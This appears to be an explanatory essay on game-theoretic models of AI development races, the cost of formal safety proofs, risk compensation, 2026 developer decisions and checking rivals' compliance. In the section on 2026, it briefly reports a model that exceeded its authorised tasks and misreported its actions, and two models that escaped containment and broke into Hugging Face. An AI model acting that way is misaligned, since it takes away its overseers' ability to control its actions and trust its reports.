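A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. In equilibrium they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so it gains εse/µ. But in the cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely, which costs it ε/n. No team wants to change its safety level when the gain equals the loss:

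se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

When two teams race with µ = 1 and e = 1, both choose a safety level of s = ½, and half of all races end in disaster. If both could commit to complete safety, each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would double from ¼ to ½. Neither team can choose complete safety alone without making its rival more likely to win.

When teams know everyone's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on its lead, Δ, and equals Δ/e, up to 1. If one team has capability 0.9 and the other 0.6, with e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.3 and runs a 70 percent risk of disaster. When each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses x/(en − e + 1), so weak teams take the biggest risks. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

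| Race | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Skill matters more (µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Less enmity (e = ½) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Each row after the first changes one thing. The race is safer when skill matters more, because a team can gain at most one point by abandoning safety, and that point matters less when capabilities are further apart. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a weak team is then unlikely to beat several others. With µ = 6 and e = ½, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 percent.

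### How small the tax would have to be

In the model, each unit of safety lowers a developer's score by one point. If better tools cut this reduction to k points, the same derivation gives s = µ/(ken), so halving the reduction doubles the safety level. In the first race, where nobody knows any capabilities, that doubling would eliminate disasters.

A proof requirement is less flexible, because a team either has an accepted proof or doesn't. Suppose that a proof costs k points and removes all risk, that an unproved AI causes a disaster 10 percent of the time, and that µ = e = 1. If both teams prove, each wins half the time. A team that skips the proof wins with probability 1 − (1 − k)²/2, and 90 percent of its wins are safe, so it gains by skipping when:

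0.9 × [1 − (1 − k)²/2] > 0.5

Two teams would both keep proving only if proof cost less than about 5.7 percent of the range between the weakest and strongest possible team (k below about 0.057). If the unproved AI caused a disaster only 1 percent of the time, the limit would fall to 0.5 percent. If it caused one 50 percent of the time, neither team would gain by skipping the proof, whatever the proof cost.

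How much extra cost developers will accept depends heavily on how dangerous they think it is to go without proof. A developer that believes its tests have made disaster unlikely will accept almost no extra cost, even if it is wrong about the tests.

### Luck, information and the price of computing

In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If k₁ and k₂ are the scores, the first competitor wins with probability:

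e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718…, not enmity, and m measures how decisive a lead is. A developer with a half-point lead wins 62 percent of races when m = 1 and 99 percent when m = 10. Races are usually more dangerous when a lead is more decisive, because cutting safety then improves a developer's odds of winning by more.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that luck has little effect on who wins. Rivals who learn that they are close cut safety to win, while those who learn that they are far apart compete less. Albert Einstein, for example, told Newsweek in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

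Jensen and colleagues studied the price of computing, which pays for AI proofs as well as for more capable AI. In their model, a developer splits its computing between performance p and safety s, where s is the odds of avoiding a disaster:

p = B × (computing for performance)^β

s = A × (computing for safety)^α × p^(−θ)

The number θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Doubling both kinds of computing multiplies the odds of safety by 2^(α − θβ). With α = β = ½, the multiplier is 1.19 when θ = ½ and 0.71 when θ = 2. Jensen and colleagues find that, among identical competitors, cheaper computing lowers safety whenever θ is greater than α/β.

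Proofs can therefore get cheaper without making the race safer. A better prover, such as one that needs fewer model calls, raises A without changing the price of performance. Cheaper chips lower the price of both proof and performance, and safety may fall if developers build larger systems that are much harder to prove. Proof effort on seL4 grew quadratically, which is a reason to worry about this, though nobody has measured θ for proofs.

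### When cheaper safety buys speed

Even an advance that helps only safety can fail to reduce risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues in which companies trade safety against performance. If a breakthrough makes every level of performance safer, a company could keep its current performance at lower risk or build a more capable system at the old level of risk. Competition encourages the second choice, which can cancel the whole benefit, an effect called risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that training with human feedback may be an example, because it made models more reliable and so may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable ones.

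Risk compensation stops when developers can't easily increase performance. If a company already builds the most capable system it can, it can't use a safety breakthrough to push performance further, so its risk falls. The model therefore implies, oddly, that small safety advances help most with the least careful companies. Among moderately careful ones, only very large advances are sure to help.

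*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses illustrative numbers to show how labs can offset part of a safety gain by speeding up. In its example, three labs race through a period of rapid progress that carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the labs kept their speed, the chance would fall to 63 percent. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66 percent. Across several such cases, speeding up cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain.

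Unlike most safety methods, a proof provides safety that a developer cannot trade for speed. A proof that a heater's controls never exceed 30 degrees holds however capable the AI behind them becomes. But the developer can still take more risk with anything the theorem doesn't cover. For example, a lab with a proved sandbox, a sealed environment for running untrusted programs, might run a more dangerous model inside it and let people act on the model's advice. Cheaper proof reduces total risk if the theorem covers the most dangerous routes to harm, or if something other than the developer's own judgement limits the risks it can take elsewhere.

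### What developers did in 2026

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who fell behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and they also responded to their opponent's last move. OpenAI had written a similar response into its safety framework, which says the company "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

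Yet in September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model gave up less often on hard tasks but did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks or accurately report what it had done. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that with safety and alignment "there's a trade-off".

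Giving up a finished product was a real loss for OpenAI, but the delay was short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. OpenAI also had strong reasons of its own to be careful. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and earlier that summer two OpenAI models had escaped containment and broken into the developer platform Hugging Face, as The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* recounts.

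The Chinese developer Moonshot accepted a measurable loss of ability in a skill that few of its customers needed. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, still far above its predecessor's 33. The model led an index of models with public weights in December, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

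Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to impose a larger cost on all AI developers. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers use a much stronger model to help build the next one. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit.

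None of these is a proof requirement. OpenAI relied on tests, Moonshot changed its training data, and Amodei's plan combines tests with a delay. OpenAI's and Moonshot's decisions show that developers will sometimes give something up for safety without a law, at least when they give up only a little or something their customers don't value. Those decisions are little evidence of whether a developer would accept proofs that slowed every release for years. Amodei's proposal isn't evidence that Anthropic would wait alone, because its rivals would have to wait too.

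The wait could still make proof more attractive. Google DeepMind's proof of Signal's core cryptography took four weeks, so a developer could do similar work within a 60-day wait without further delay. The xv6 project took 102 days, longer than even the longer wait. Neither project proved anything about a model's weights, which the wait is mainly meant to make safer.

Sacks's objection would partly apply to a proof requirement. The strongest AI provers run on models from companies the rule would regulate, so a small rival might have to buy its proofs from Anthropic or OpenAI. A regulator could reduce these companies' advantage by publishing the specifications and proof libraries, and by accepting proofs from any source, since checking a proof doesn't depend on who wrote it.

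### A rule that binds everyone

Firms can sometimes hold back without a rule. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms whose AI becomes dangerous when its capabilities get ahead of a safety threshold. The threshold rises at speed g, compared with a maximum development speed of 1. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If the hazard beyond the threshold is a constant λ, two tied firms at the threshold are both at least as well off keeping pace with safety as racing when:

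λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

With α − β = 0.2, the hazard must be at least 0.1 when g = 0.5, but only 0.02 when g = 0.9. If cheaper proof makes safety advance faster, it makes restraint more attractive. But even when both firms would gain from restraint, they can race because each expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh find that this can happen even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI.

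A shared rule avoids the problem by slowing everyone at once. Gan compares several possibilities for the three labs:

| Who slows down | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 75% |
| One lab, to the pace that would suit all three | 57% |
| All three, with a delay of at most 12 months | 47% |
| All three, with no limit on the delay | 6% |

One lab acting alone achieves 27 percent of what the common rule does. A racing lab in this model accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers its cumulative hazard, the sum of its monthly risks, by at least 0.083. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough, a threshold 33 times lower. When Gan starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the threshold is only about 7 times lower. Gan chose the strength of competition so that the labs would race at an assumed speed, so the model isn't evidence of how fast real labs race. It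 does explain why a developer might refuse a proof requirement for itself but support one for the whole industry.

The industry's existing agreement is much weaker. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method. Gan points out that it doesn't limit the speed of development, so each lab still gains as much as before from racing.

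A binding rule would also have to satisfy competition law, since an agreement among rivals to slow down may restrict what customers can buy. Gan argues for treating safety standards differently from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. A standard that specified which theorems a product must satisfy, and left each company to find the proofs, would be closer to ordinary technical standard-setting than a limit on research would.

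### Checking a rival's compliance

Rivals have to be able to detect cheating, but detection alone may not be enough. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in *Racing to Ruin* that when two firms have little trust in each other's rationality, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even though each firm sees immediately when the other stops.

A machine-checked proof requires less trust than an audit. An auditor has to judge whether a company's tests were good enough, and a rival may doubt the auditor's skill or independence. With a proof, both companies can run the same checker or write their own. Two checkers each checked the 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released in November 2026 in less than half an hour. Developers in different countries could therefore confirm each other's proofs even if they trusted neither the other company nor the AI that wrote the proofs.

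Competing developers would first have to agree on the specification, and each would want one that its own products could meet cheaply. Checking a proof also requires access to the program it covers, which the developer may want to keep secret. An inspector trusted by both sides could run the checker in private and report only the result, but relying on an inspector brings back some of the trust that proof was supposed to replace. Somebody would also have to confirm that the company runs the same program that the proof covers.

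Unreleased systems are the hardest to check. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, restraint is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide new capabilities, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. A company could submit valid proofs for every product it sells while using an unproved model in-house to build the next one. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposed chips, which run only proved code, would prevent this only if rivals could also make sure nobody was using other chips.
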